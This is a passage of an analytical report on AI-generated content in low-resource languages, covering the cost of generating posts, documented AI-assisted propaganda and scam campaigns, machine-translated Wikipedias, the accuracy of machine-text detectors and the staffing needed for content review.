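Community notes mostly deal with different claims from those that fact-checkers cover, though Meta says that notes now label twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme did. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% for X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and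 voter fraud. This comparison covers one fact-checker in one country, but volunteers are unlikely to do better in languages with far fewer of them.

Meta can reduce the spread of a post when a fact-checker rates it false, but it doesn't do so when a post receives a note. If notes replace fact-checks in a language where few notes appear, most false posts in that language will lose both the label and the reduced distribution.

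The Oversight Board advised Meta to delay community notes in places where it can't get enough contributors from each language group. It also warned that the word "helpful" may mean something different in translation, which would affect what the ratings measure. The 16 countries in Meta's test include Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador, home to millions of Quechua speakers. A successful test among Spanish speakers there would not show that the system works in Quechua.

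Adding notes in one language but not another could make things slightly worse for people who read both. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the others seem more accurate. Someone used to seeing notes on false posts in Spanish may assume that a Quechua post without one has passed the same check.

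## How cheaply can AI produce content in these languages, and what use has been observed?

A language model can write 10,000 short posts in Hausa for a few dollars, while a human writer would probably cost hundreds. There are fewer documented cases of propagandists or scammers using AI in low-resource languages than this price would suggest, and few include audience figures. The clearest estimates of how much content is machine-made are for small Wikipedias, where volunteers have published many uncorrected machine translations.

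### The price of 10,000 posts

AI companies charge separately for input tokens (the instructions) and output tokens (the text the model writes). Suppose that each post has about 40 words, or 50 tokens in English, and that the producer gives the model 100 tokens of English instructions per post. That makes 1 million input tokens and, for English posts, 500,000 output tokens. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, list the price of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, on November 5 as $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. The bill is then:

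cost = $0.25 + $1.00 × (tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English for the same content)

The table uses ratios for GPT-5 mini's tokeniser. Arimbur and colleagues measured the ratio for Santali, an Indian language, written in its own script. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) gives the others, based on token counts in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Language | Tokens relative to English | Cost of 10,000 posts |
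|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $1.25 |
| Swahili | 1.42 | $1.67 |
| Quechua | 1.59 | $1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.77 | $2.02 |
| Hausa | 2.15 | $2.40 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | $3.39 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | $7.01 |
| Santali | 13.72 | $13.97 |

The ratios are rough. Câmara, whose company develops its own language models, measured legal text, which differs from social media posts. Another measurement gave Hausa a ratio of 1.35, which would lower its total to $1.60. GPT-5 mini can also use output tokens for reasoning before it writes, which could multiply every total in the table.

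A producer can often avoid most of the extra cost by choosing a different model. Arimbur and colleagues found that the Santali ratio falls from 13.72 to 1.81 with a tokeniser from Sarvam, an Indian developer. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) found Khmer ratios from 2.43 with Google's Gemma 3 to 14.32 with a tokeniser from the French company Mistral. Producers can't tell which provider is cheapest from prices per token, because tokenisers produce different token counts even for the same English text. One set of English news texts came to 84,000 tokens with Anthropic's Claude and 52,000–54,000 with the others.

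Falling prices also make the ratios less important. In July, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). After a cut that size, writing in Amharic costs only about a third more than writing in English did before the cut.

The strongest models cost more. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At these prices, the English posts would cost $28. If this model splits text into tokens as GPT-5 mini does, the Hausa posts would cost $51 and the Amharic posts $143.

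Human labour would still cost much more, although the rates here are assumptions, not market data. A writer earning $2 an hour, roughly the pay of Facebook's contract moderators in Nairobi, and producing 30 posts an hour would take 333 hours and cost about $670. A translator charging five cents a word would cost $20,000. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* similarly describes deepfakes as much cheaper than troll farms staffed by people.

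Tokenisation adds only $1.15 to the Hausa bill, so it does little to limit production. Checking the posts would cost far more than generating them, adding about $110 if a Hausa speaker earned $2 an hour and spent 20 seconds on each post. A producer can skip this step, but one who doesn't read Hausa then won't know what they are publishing.

AI speech is also cheap to produce. OpenAI charges $0.034 a minute for live translation, or about $2 an hour, though the price doesn't indicate how well the translation works in Hausa.

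### How good is the output?

Models write and translate less fluently in the least-resourced languages, which limits propagandists and scammers as well as the people who oversee content. The garbled chatbot answers in Azime and colleagues' test are one sign of this lower fluency. The Igbo and Tumbuka translations that Abdullahi and colleagues discarded are weaker evidence, because the automatic check that rejected them may be unreliable in these languages.

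AI tools such as Google Translate have frequently produced nonsense in Greenlandic, according to a member of Wikipedia's language committee quoted in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. By contrast, Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* describes AI-written propaganda in Tibetan as fluent, though Graphika, which sells monitoring of online influence, does not explain who judged the Tibetan.

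Producers who can't read a language also miss errors that a speaker would catch at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an English article that called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light". In another Russian operation, a French video caption contained a basic grammatical mistake. Operators who overlook such mistakes in English and French would probably overlook more in Hausa.

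Readers may distrust a news article full of odd phrases, but odd phrasing matters less in a scammer's text message, which only has to get a reply.

The documented campaigns offer little evidence about cloned or synthetic speech in low-resource languages. The clearest example of a synthetic speaker aimed at African audiences is an AI newsreader that presented videos in French.

### Propaganda and scams

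AI companies can see what their users ask for, so they can confirm directly that someone used a model. Outside investigators usually have to infer it from the published material. The table combines Graphika's findings with three OpenAI reports on misuse: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

| Case | Language and medium | Scale | Reach | Evidence of AI use |
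|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan exile elections | Articles in Tibetan and English; cartoons | 103 X accounts, plus accounts on Tumblr | No figures | Graphika, from the volume and fluency |
| "Wrong Number" job scam | Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Haitian Creole and major languages; text messages and chats | Unknown | Some people paid; number unknown | OpenAI, from ChatGPT accounts |
| "Date Bait" romance scam | Indonesian; adverts and chats | Hundreds of targets at a time, by the scammers' account | Thousands of dollars a day, by the scammers' account | OpenAI, from customer accounts |
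| Bangladesh's election | Facebook videos | Several videos | No figures | Rumor Scanner, a Bangladeshi fact-checker, cited by Graphika |
| "No Bell" propaganda in Africa | English; articles and Facebook pages | 53 articles under one invented byline | About 3,000 followers on one page | OpenAI, from a ChatGPT account |
| "Stop News" propaganda in Africa | French; news-style videos | 56 videos on TikTok, 50 on YouTube | 87 to 63,300 views per TikTok video | OpenAI, from ChatGPT accounts |

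The Tibetan case is the clearest political use of a low-resource language. In early 2026, accounts linked to Spamouflage, a Chinese state-linked influence operation, attacked candidates for the Tibetan government-in-exile. They published articles in Tibetan and English at the same time, and some accused the election commission of ignoring complaints. Graphika thinks AI most likely made it possible to produce so much content in both languages for such a small electorate.

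The campaign seems to have reached few people. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) found the same operation on Meta's platforms. According to Tibetan Review's *China-linked online disinformation campaign targetted the exile Tibetan election*, DFRLab's researchers linked 90 Facebook accounts and 13 Instagram profiles to the campaign and concluded that it largely failed to gain traction. The most common target, the government's leader Penpa Tsering, won re-election with 61% of the vote. The posts may have changed some votes, but there is no sign that they changed many.

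The "Wrong Number" scammers, who probably worked in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to translate incoming messages into Chinese and their replies into the other person's language. A scammer who knew no Kinyarwanda could therefore target people who spoke nothing else. The scammers offered high pay for trivial tasks, such as liking social media posts, then asked recruits for deposits of up to several hundred dollars. OpenAI found reports that some victims had paid, but not how many of them spoke Kinyarwanda or Swahili. OpenAI's investigators also used AI translation, which they say helped them disrupt the scam quickly.

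In "Date Bait", a more elaborate operation, an AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service and passed Indonesian men on to human scammers. The operation still employed Indonesian speakers, and ChatGPT translated between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors. OpenAI could not verify the earnings the scammers discussed. It thinks targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded.

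The two propaganda operations aimed at Africa worked in English and French, so a Kenyan who reads only Swahili would have needed a translation to read their content. In "No Bell", a user who mainly prompted in English produced articles and posts for supposed news pages in countries including Kenya and Ghana. Articles from "No Bell" appeared on real African news sites, which probably helped the operation more than its Facebook pages did.

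There are several possible reasons why more campaigns in low-resource languages have not been found. Propagandists may prefer languages that many elites and journalists read. They may also use models that OpenAI can't monitor. OpenAI reports that Chinese operators have used locally deployed models, which leave no record with an outside provider. Investigators are also probably less likely to notice a campaign in Oromo than one in English. The campaign in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, produced text only in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how much propaganda exists in each language.

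### Why cheap text may reach nobody

In an operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food", a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with a single prompt. Six appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

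The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. Generating 10,000 posts would cost a negligible part of that, even with an expensive model. Cheap text removes one obstacle for such a team, but the team would still need to find an audience.

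A campaign in Hausa got much further without any reported use of AI. HumAngle's *Nigeria Is Facing An Information War In Its Own Language* describes how supporters of Niger's military government invited Hausa-speaking journalists from Nigeria to a summit in August 2024, where politicians gave speeches against the West. That December, Niger's ruler, General Tchiani, claimed in Hausa on state television that France had paid Nigeria to host a military base. TikTok accounts spread similar stories.

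HumAngle surveyed people in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, and found that 50% of respondents believed Tchiani's claims, 30% were undecided and 20% rejected them. HumAngle gives no sample size, and some respondents may have held these views before the speech. Still, a familiar leader who speaks Hausa on television probably persuades more people than thousands of posts from unknown accounts. If so, AI would be most useful to people who already have an audience.

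AI-made political content can also reach a large audience as entertainment. Creators uploaded more than 40 deepfake music videos about Burkina Faso's ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, to YouTube in one week, according to the BBC's *How influencers dey use deepfakes, celebrities and misinformation glorify Burkina Faso junta*. A deepfake that paired Traoré with the singer R. Kelly drew 1.8 million views. Another video had a "work of fiction" label, but several YouTube channels retold its story as fact. View counts don't measure how many people were misled, and a viewer may enjoy a song without understanding its words.

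### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

Volunteers have put large amounts of machine-translated text online without intending to deceive. People working on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40–60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). The magazine also audited the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

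These estimates are for encyclopaedia articles, so they can't be applied to Facebook posts or the web as a whole. A small Wikipedia is unusually easy to fill, because one enthusiastic user with translation software can add more articles than all its native-speaking contributors combined. Some of the articles may also have very few readers.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia accumulated machine-made nonsense and lacked speakers to correct it. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, according to Meta-Wiki. Kenneth Wehr, a German who took over the site around 2021, began by deleting almost everything. Wikipedia's language committee later accepted a proposal to close the site, partly because the nonsense could misrepresent the language.

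A Wikipedia in a tiny language can do better if speakers of the language run it. National Geographic's *How do you save a language from extinction?* reports that the Wikipedia in Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland, has 6,050 articles. An editor of the only daily newspaper in the language leads the work, and the community is also developing a spelling and grammar checker. The main difference from Greenlandic is probably that the Inari Sámi project has people who can tell a good sentence from a bad one.

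### From web page to training data

Developers train language models on web text, including Wikipedia. If a Greenlandic page contains an invented word, a model may learn it as real Greenlandic. Someone then uses that model to translate another article and publishes the result unchecked, adding more errors to the text that developers collect. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) gives a similar account and notes that some people who publish such pages are trying to help their languages catch up.

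Developers can filter out bad text before training, but software needs some knowledge of a language to recognise nonsense in it, so the filters are likely to be weakest in the languages that most need them. Developers could instead try to remove all AI-written text, but how well this works depends on how accurately software can identify it.

A small amount of generated text can make a large difference in a language with little human text. The 10,000 posts in the earlier example would total roughly 2 megabytes. MADLAD, the collection of web pages, contains only 5 megabytes of Wolof, and someone could generate the same amount for about $5. Matching its 630 megabytes of Hausa would cost around $700. English has so much human text that a few more megabytes would make no noticeable difference.

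These sums describe what a producer could do, but there is no evidence here that anyone has done it. Much of the generated text would also never enter a training set, because developers can't collect private messages and usually remove duplicates. Public web pages and Wikipedia articles are more likely to be included.

Such text could eventually make oversight harder, even if no reader believed its false claims. If a classifier's initial training text is mostly literal translations from English, the classifier may become worse at recognizing the slang and insults that speakers use. This is an inference, because the accounts of small Wikipedias describe errors on the pages, not tests of models trained on them. To test it, researchers could train two otherwise identical classifiers, one with the machine-translated pages and one without, and compare them on posts by native speakers.

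## Can machine-generated content in these languages be detected?

A machine-text detector estimates whether AI wrote a text. Developers could use one to filter training data, and investigators to look for AI-run campaigns. Detectors made for English can fail in other languages. One flagged human-written Kazakh more often than AI-written Kazakh. A detector trained and calibrated on Kazakh did far better, but mainly on texts longer than a typical social media post.

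### Predictability and labelled examples

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, often with a quantity called perplexity. The model goes through the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−average of the logarithms of these probabilities)

If every token in a text had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. AI text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because models favour likely words. Binoculars, a well-known perplexity-based detector, compares how two language models rate the same text.

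Such a detector needs few or no examples of AI text, but it needs a language model that knows the language. A model that has learned little Kazakh will probably rate most Kazakh text as unlikely, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, ran Binoculars on Kazakh with several pairs of models. The AUC was 0.93 with Google's Gemma 4 but 0.51, about chance, with Alibaba's Qwen3. Gemma may have had an advantage because Gemini, which shares its technology, wrote some of the AI texts.

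Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and AI texts. They can learn from features such as sentence length, which varies less in AI-written Kazakh than in human Kazakh. To train them, developers need texts that people definitely wrote. Researchers often use pages published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but some of those pages may have been machine-translated.

AI developers can also build a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into a model's choice of words. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves watermarks out of its comparison of detectors because outsiders usually can't access the internals of the models that produce the text.

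### Both kinds of error in Kazakh

Kazakh has its own language models and more language technology than many low-resource languages, so detectors may well do worse in Wolof or Quechua than in Kazakh. Ozaman collected 3,811 human passages from encyclopaedia, news, educational and other web pages that predate ChatGPT. It also includes 5,597 passages from nine AI systems, some written entirely by AI and others translated, edited or continued from human text.

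The table shows results for fully AI-written passages from four of these systems. The first five detectors are free to download and were trained on English text. mDeBERTa is a small multilingual model that Ozaman trained on Kazakh. AINA-KK-Det, the detector Ozaman released, combines a version of mDeBERTa with Binoculars. A Kazakh cut-off is set to flag about 1% of human-written Kazakh passages.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed | 50-word human excerpts flagged |
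|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 47.8% | 14.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 31.4% | 82.0% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.8% | 80.4% | 9.9% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars with Gemma 4, Kazakh cut-off | 0.8% | 49.7% | 3.0% |
| mDeBERTa, default cut-off | 7.6% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| mDeBERTa, Kazakh cut-off | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| AINA-KK-Det | 0.9% | 14.8% | 1.0% |

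HC3 flagged nothing, so its false positive rate was zero. A vendor could truthfully advertise that rate, so buyers should also ask for the miss rate. Kazakh universities use a detector whose maker says it has reduced false positives to 1%. Ozaman did not test commercial detectors, and several of the best-known ones, including Turnitin and GPTZero, do not list Kazakh as a supported language.

If AI had written 5% of the texts, 97% of those flagged by TMR and 93% of those flagged by Fakespot would be human-written, compared with about 17% for AINA-KK-Det. Adjusting the cut-off does not make the English-trained detectors usable. When Ozaman reset them to flag 1% of human-written Kazakh, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages.

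The cut-off mattered a great deal for mDeBERTa, even though the model already ranked the texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. Ozaman recalibrated the cut-off with 391 human passages that the model had not trained on, and false alarms fell from 76 to 8 per 1,000 human texts. Collecting a few hundred local texts is a cheap precaution for a university or platform. The small sample leaves some uncertainty about the new false alarm rate, which has a 95% interval of 1 to 37 per 1,000.

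Short texts are harder to classify. At the default cut-off, mDeBERTa flagged almost a quarter of human excerpts cut to 50 words. One likely reason is that the AI passages in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so the model learned to treat brevity as a sign of AI. With the Kazakh cut-off, it flagged only 1% of the human excerpts but missed about a third of AI excerpts of the same length. AINA-KK-Det missed 59% of those AI excerpts, so a platform that relied on it would overlook most AI-written posts of about 50 words, even if nobody had tried to disguise them.

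Ozaman's detectors also often missed text from two models built for Kazakh, KazLLM and Sherkala. With the Kazakh cut-off, mDeBERTa caught at least 97% of the passages from each global model but only 47% of KazLLM's and 63% of Sherkala's. The lower rates could be due to the models' Kazakh training, their size or their origin, since both are small models derived from Meta's Llama. When Ozaman added the two models' output to the training data, mDeBERTa caught more of it but wrongly flagged 82% of 50-word human excerpts at the default cut-off.

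Most of the detectors failed when the text was converted to another alphabet. Kazakh uses Cyrillic, but the government is moving it to a Latin alphabet. When Ozaman used software to convert the passages to the new alphabet, mDeBERTa caught none of the AI text. It caught 99% when they were converted back to Cyrillic first. Converting the text back worked better here than it did for classifiers of romanised Bangla, probably because the official Latin alphabet for Kazakh preserves nearly all the spelling distinctions. Ozaman did not test the improvised Latin spellings that people use in messages.

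Real Kazakh texts may be harder to classify than these passages. A simple statistical model reached an AUC of 0.979 using only 23 surface features, such as punctuation and the spread of sentence lengths. The human passages were extracts from published pages and the AI ones were complete compositions, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell extracts from compositions. Ozaman, a native speaker, also judged about a third of a final sample of human passages defective, some because they broke off or read like machine translation. These defects don't fully explain the English-trained detectors' errors, since TMR flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages.

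### BLUFF's 58 low-resource languages

The broadest test is in *BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026), which covers human and AI news articles and social media posts in 78 languages, 58 of them low-resource. The researchers trained several small multilingual models to separate human from AI text, either on all the languages together or only on better-resourced ones (the paper describes these as English alone in one place and 20 major languages in another). The table shows macro-F1 scores, where guessing would score about 50.

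| Model | Trained on better-resourced languages: major | Trained on better-resourced languages: low-resource | Trained on all: major | Trained on all: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 87.3 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 91.2 |
| mDeBERTa | 87.2 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 89.5 |
| LaBSE | 82.4 | 78.5 | 88.7 | 93.2 |

The gap between languages was modest without training in the low-resource languages, and training in them reversed it. General-purpose models of up to 8 billion parameters, asked to judge the texts without training, did much worse, scoring between about 49 and 58 in the low-resource languages. Larger current models might do better. The 25-point gap that Lucas and colleagues report in their summary is for a different task, in which models also had to judge whether the text was true.

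These averages are encouraging, but macro-F1 is a poor measure of how often a detector would wrongly flag human writing in Hausa. Lucas and colleagues also collected no human-written originals in about 20 of the languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Zulu, although they machine-translated human texts from other languages. Scores also vary erratically between languages. One model trained on better-resourced languages scored 100 in Hausa and 73 in Swahili.

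The reversed gap could mean that AI writes more clumsily in low-resource languages and so is easier to spot. It could also come from how the dataset was built. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found that in a Russian collection, a document's source alone was typically enough to separate human from AI texts perfectly. A detector that learns differences between sources will do worse when human and AI texts appear on the same website.

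### Do neighbouring languages help?

If a language has no training data, a developer might train a detector on a closely related language. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) tested this with seven Central European languages. They trained four models on 31 combinations of five of the languages, using the same number of texts each time, and kept Slovak and Slovenian for testing.

Training detectors on a closely related language helped surprisingly little. Detectors trained only on German had an average AUC of 0.959 in Slovak, practically the same as those trained on Czech (0.960), which Slovak speakers can largely understand. In Slovenian, training on Croatian, also a South Slavic language, gave the worst average AUC, 0.859, compared with 0.945 for Polish. Detectors trained on a mixture of German, Hungarian and Polish reached 0.969 in Slovak and 0.953 in Slovenian.

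A developer without Hausa data should therefore probably train on several varied languages rather than only the one closest to Hausa. But all seven languages here use the Latin alphabet and have far more text than Hausa. A different script may be a bigger obstacle. In a separate test by Lucas and colleagues, which involved distinguishing true news from false, F1 averaged 69 when the training and test languages shared a script and 52 when they did not.

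Statistical detectors such as Binoculars don't have to learn from examples in each language. Wu and colleagues compared 12 detectors in eight major languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The trained classifiers were more accurate overall, but their performance fell more in languages they had not trained on. The F1 of Binoculars fell only from 76 to 74 in that test, while the best trained classifier averaged 96 across all conditions. This stability doesn't guarantee that Binoculars will work in a low-resource language, since the Kazakh results show that it can drop to chance when the underlying models don't suit the language.

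In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) propose a different statistic, the change in perplexity after the sentences in each paragraph are shuffled. They expect shuffling to disrupt AI text more than human text, because models generate words one after another without planning the whole. In tests covering 18 languages, they report up to 17 times fewer false positives than earlier methods, but this is a best case and not a result for any particular language. The method still needs sample human and AI texts to establish what changes are typical. It may also work less well on short posts, because a random shuffle leaves two sentences in their original order half the time.

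Language coverage is improving slowly. *MULTITuDE* (2023) tested detectors in 11 languages and called non-European languages a blind spot. *IndicDetect* (2026) adds a benchmark for Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, including tests with altered characters in their scripts.

### Human writing in machine translation

Suppose a Nigerian nurse writes health advice in English and posts a Hausa version made with Google Translate. A person wrote the advice, but software chose every Hausa word. Whether a detector should flag the post depends on what the detector is used for. A developer filtering training data would want to exclude bad Hausa, while a university checking a translated essay might only care whether the student did the thinking.

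Detectors often miss machine-translated text. With the Kazakh cut-off, mDeBERTa flagged only 7.9% of Ozaman's machine translations from Russian. Kirichenko cites a Russian benchmark in which accuracy was 99% for freely generated text but only 62% for machine translations. This weakness matters for small Wikipedias, where uncorrected translations are the main problem. Training detectors on examples labelled as translations might help, since Ozaman's classifier had none. When Lucas and colleagues trained LaBSE on all the languages to separate human, AI-written, machine-translated and jointly written texts, it scored 82 in the low-resource ones, compared with 25 for guessing.

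Translating texts into English to use an English detector makes false positives more likely. Macko and Kopal describe a 2023 study in which Weber-Wulff and colleagues translated human-written texts from languages such as Bosnian, Latvian and Slovak into English. Detectors wrongly flagged these translations as machine-generated more often than texts that people had written in English.

Other mixtures of human and machine writing also have no single correct label. Ozaman's mDeBERTa flagged 7.7% of human passages that AI had polished, but 82.5% of passages that AI had continued from about 50 words of human writing. A flag alone does not show how much of a passage a person wrote.

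### AI-written and false are different things

A detector can't establish that a text is false or harmful, even when it correctly identifies whether a person or AI wrote it. A detector that worked correctly would not have flagged a transcript of the televised claims that Niger's ruler made about a French base, because a person made them. It could, however, flag a clinic notice that a Hausa speaker drafted with ChatGPT, even if the notice was accurate. BLUFF labels truth and authorship separately, and more than half of its 78,443 samples made with AI are real news that AI has edited or rewritten.

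A platform that removed everything a detector flagged could do harm even if the detector were perfect. Speakers of low-resource languages may rely on AI translation to join discussions held mostly in English or French, and the platform would remove their translated posts along with propaganda.

Detection is more useful for investigating groups of accounts. If AI wrote 100 posts of about 50 words in Kazakh, AINA-KK-Det would flag about 41 of them, compared with about one if people had written them. That difference could support an investigator's suspicion of a coordinated campaign, even though no single flag proves much. The comparison assumes errors are independent, but Ozaman found that the detector flagged human passages without digits about six times as often as those with digits. A group of people writing about the same subject in the same style could therefore produce a cluster of false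 alarms.

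## Does generation outpace review?

Machine-written posts in Hausa cost far less to produce than to check. But reviewers read only the posts that software ranks as most suspicious, so their workload depends on how good the ranking is as well as on how much people and machines publish. A bad ranking can add more work than a doubling of posts. Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether AI-generated content has lengthened the review queue in any low-resource language.

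### How many reviewers a language needs

The number of reviewers follows from three quantities:

reviewers needed = posts per day × share of the ranked queue that must be read ÷ posts one reviewer handles per day

Suppose a platform gets 1,000,000 posts a day in some language, reviewers have to read the top 3.2% of the ranking, and each reviewer handles 500 posts a day. The platform needs 64 reviewers. If the number of posts doubles, it needs 128. If the ranking is also weaker, so that reviewers have to read the top 10% to find the same share of the harmful posts, it needs 400. In this example, the weaker ranking adds 272 reviewers, compared with 64 for the doubling.

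The 3.2% comes from Twitter, where reviewing that share of tweets would have found about half of the hateful ones, so even a full team of 64 would miss the other half. Five hundred posts a day is slightly faster than Facebook's contract moderators in Nairobi worked. Having three people judge each post would triple all these staffing numbers.

### One day of Twitter in eight languages

The 3.2% comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after each was posted. From these they drew 540,000 original tweets, 45,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets were in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Two-thirds of each sample was random. For the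 rest, tweets with more early likes, replies and shares were more likely to be selected.

Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's rules. Their agreement was moderate (0.50, where 1 is perfect). On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day across the eight languages. An average of 0.025% of tweets contained violent hate, such as calls to kill members of a group.

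Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. They also ran publicly available hate-speech classifiers on the random samples and kept the best one for each language. The last column of the table gives that classifier's average precision, which is the precision at each hateful tweet's place in its ranking, averaged over all the hateful tweets. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the same as the prevalence of hateful tweets.

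| Language | Tweets that were hateful | Hateful tweets gone after five months | Average precision of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 36 of 181 | 31% |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 35 of 151 | 2% |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 17 of 97 | 28% |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 17 of 76 | 8% |
| German | 0.25% | 12 of 74 | 12% |
| English | 0.19% | 15 of 58 | 11% |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 9 of 37 | 8% |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 3 of 32 | 21% |

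Only 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, compared with 56% of scam tweets and 50% of adult content, and users had probably deleted some of the hateful ones themselves. After adjusting for features such as the age of the account, Tonneau and colleagues found that scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted the hateful tweets and 8.2% of the other users.

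Removal rates for hateful tweets ranged from 9% in Portuguese (only 3 tweets) to 26% in English (only 15 tweets). The researchers found no reliable difference between languages in how much more likely hateful tweets were to disappear than other tweets. Their test could only detect differences of at least about 18 to 26 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that Twitter treated the languages equally.

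The rankings differed much more. No cut-off in any language gave both high precision and high recall, partly because the classifiers gave high scores to tweets that were rude but didn't attack a protected group. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded, also had to flag a great many harmless tweets to find most of the hateful ones. But hateful tweets tended to rank near the top, which is enough for triage. Results were worst in Turkish, where the best classifier was Google's Perspective, which did not officially support the language.

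English scored far below French, so a language's resources can't be the whole explanation. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper using tweets from the same day, suggests that existing datasets cover the wrong kinds of hate. Attacks on political groups were common in real English tweets but rare in those datasets. Across 12 languages and countries, classifiers did better where the targets of hate in the labelled data more closely matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data.

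None of the eight languages is strictly low-resource. Even Turkish and Indonesian have far more text and tools than Hausa or Quechua. The ranking may well be worse in those languages, but that is an inference. The tweets also date from two months before the release of ChatGPT, so they show only how well platforms reviewed content before AI text became easy to generate.

### What the reported staff could have prevented

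Tonneau and colleagues also simulated a team of reviewers working through the ranking. Each tweet's place in the queue depended on its hate score and its early engagement, meaning the likes, replies, retweets and quotes it received in its first ten minutes:

priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

Three reviewers judged each tweet, and each reviewer handled 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, which works out to 267 fully reviewed tweets per reviewer per day. The researchers took the number of moderators per language from a 2023 report by X, formerly Twitter. They assumed that 31% of these moderators worked on hate speech, which was hate speech's share of manual moderation decisions in 2024.

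With this staff, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages, using early engagement as a stand-in for views. The average excludes Indonesian and Turkish, for which X reported no figures. Review would have made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators would have prevented most of the exposure in German, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many.

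Some assumptions make review look harder than it is, because platforms often let one person decide and X had more staff on the day of the tweets than at the time of the report. Others make it look easier, because the simulated reviewers always reach a tweet before it spreads further and always recognise hate. The 24.5% is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in all eight languages would take 21,665 full-time positions and cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one reviewer per tweet, it would take 7,222 positions and cost 2.6% of revenue. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue under the stricter assumptions, and German about $21 million. The paper concludes that hate stays online because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits.

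This is convincing for English and German but less so for the other languages. On the paper's own costs and wages, English, French and German would need only about 2,000 of the 21,665 positions, even though these three languages had more tweets than the other five combined. The paper says that Arabic and Turkish, where detection is hardest, drive up the total. Much of the cost in those languages comes from weak detection. A platform could still pay it, but better ranking would make it much smaller. Low wages hide part of the difference between languages, since the researchers assumed $4.53 an hour for Arabic reviewers and $20 for English ones.

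### Smaller workloads in Kenya and Nigeria

A small community may need few reviewers even if the ranking is poor. *HateDay* used a broader definition of hate that included attacks on political groups, and found that reading the top-ranked 10% of tweets would catch 70–90% of the hate in most languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish. That 10% was 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If each reviewer read 500 tweets a day, Kenya would need 39 reviewers and English would need 10,200.

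Hiring 39 people would be a minor expense for a large platform. For a language such as Oromo or Luo, finding and keeping people who know the language and its politics might be harder. The Kenyan figures are uncertain because most of the tweets were in English and only 31 of the 20,000 in the sample were hateful.

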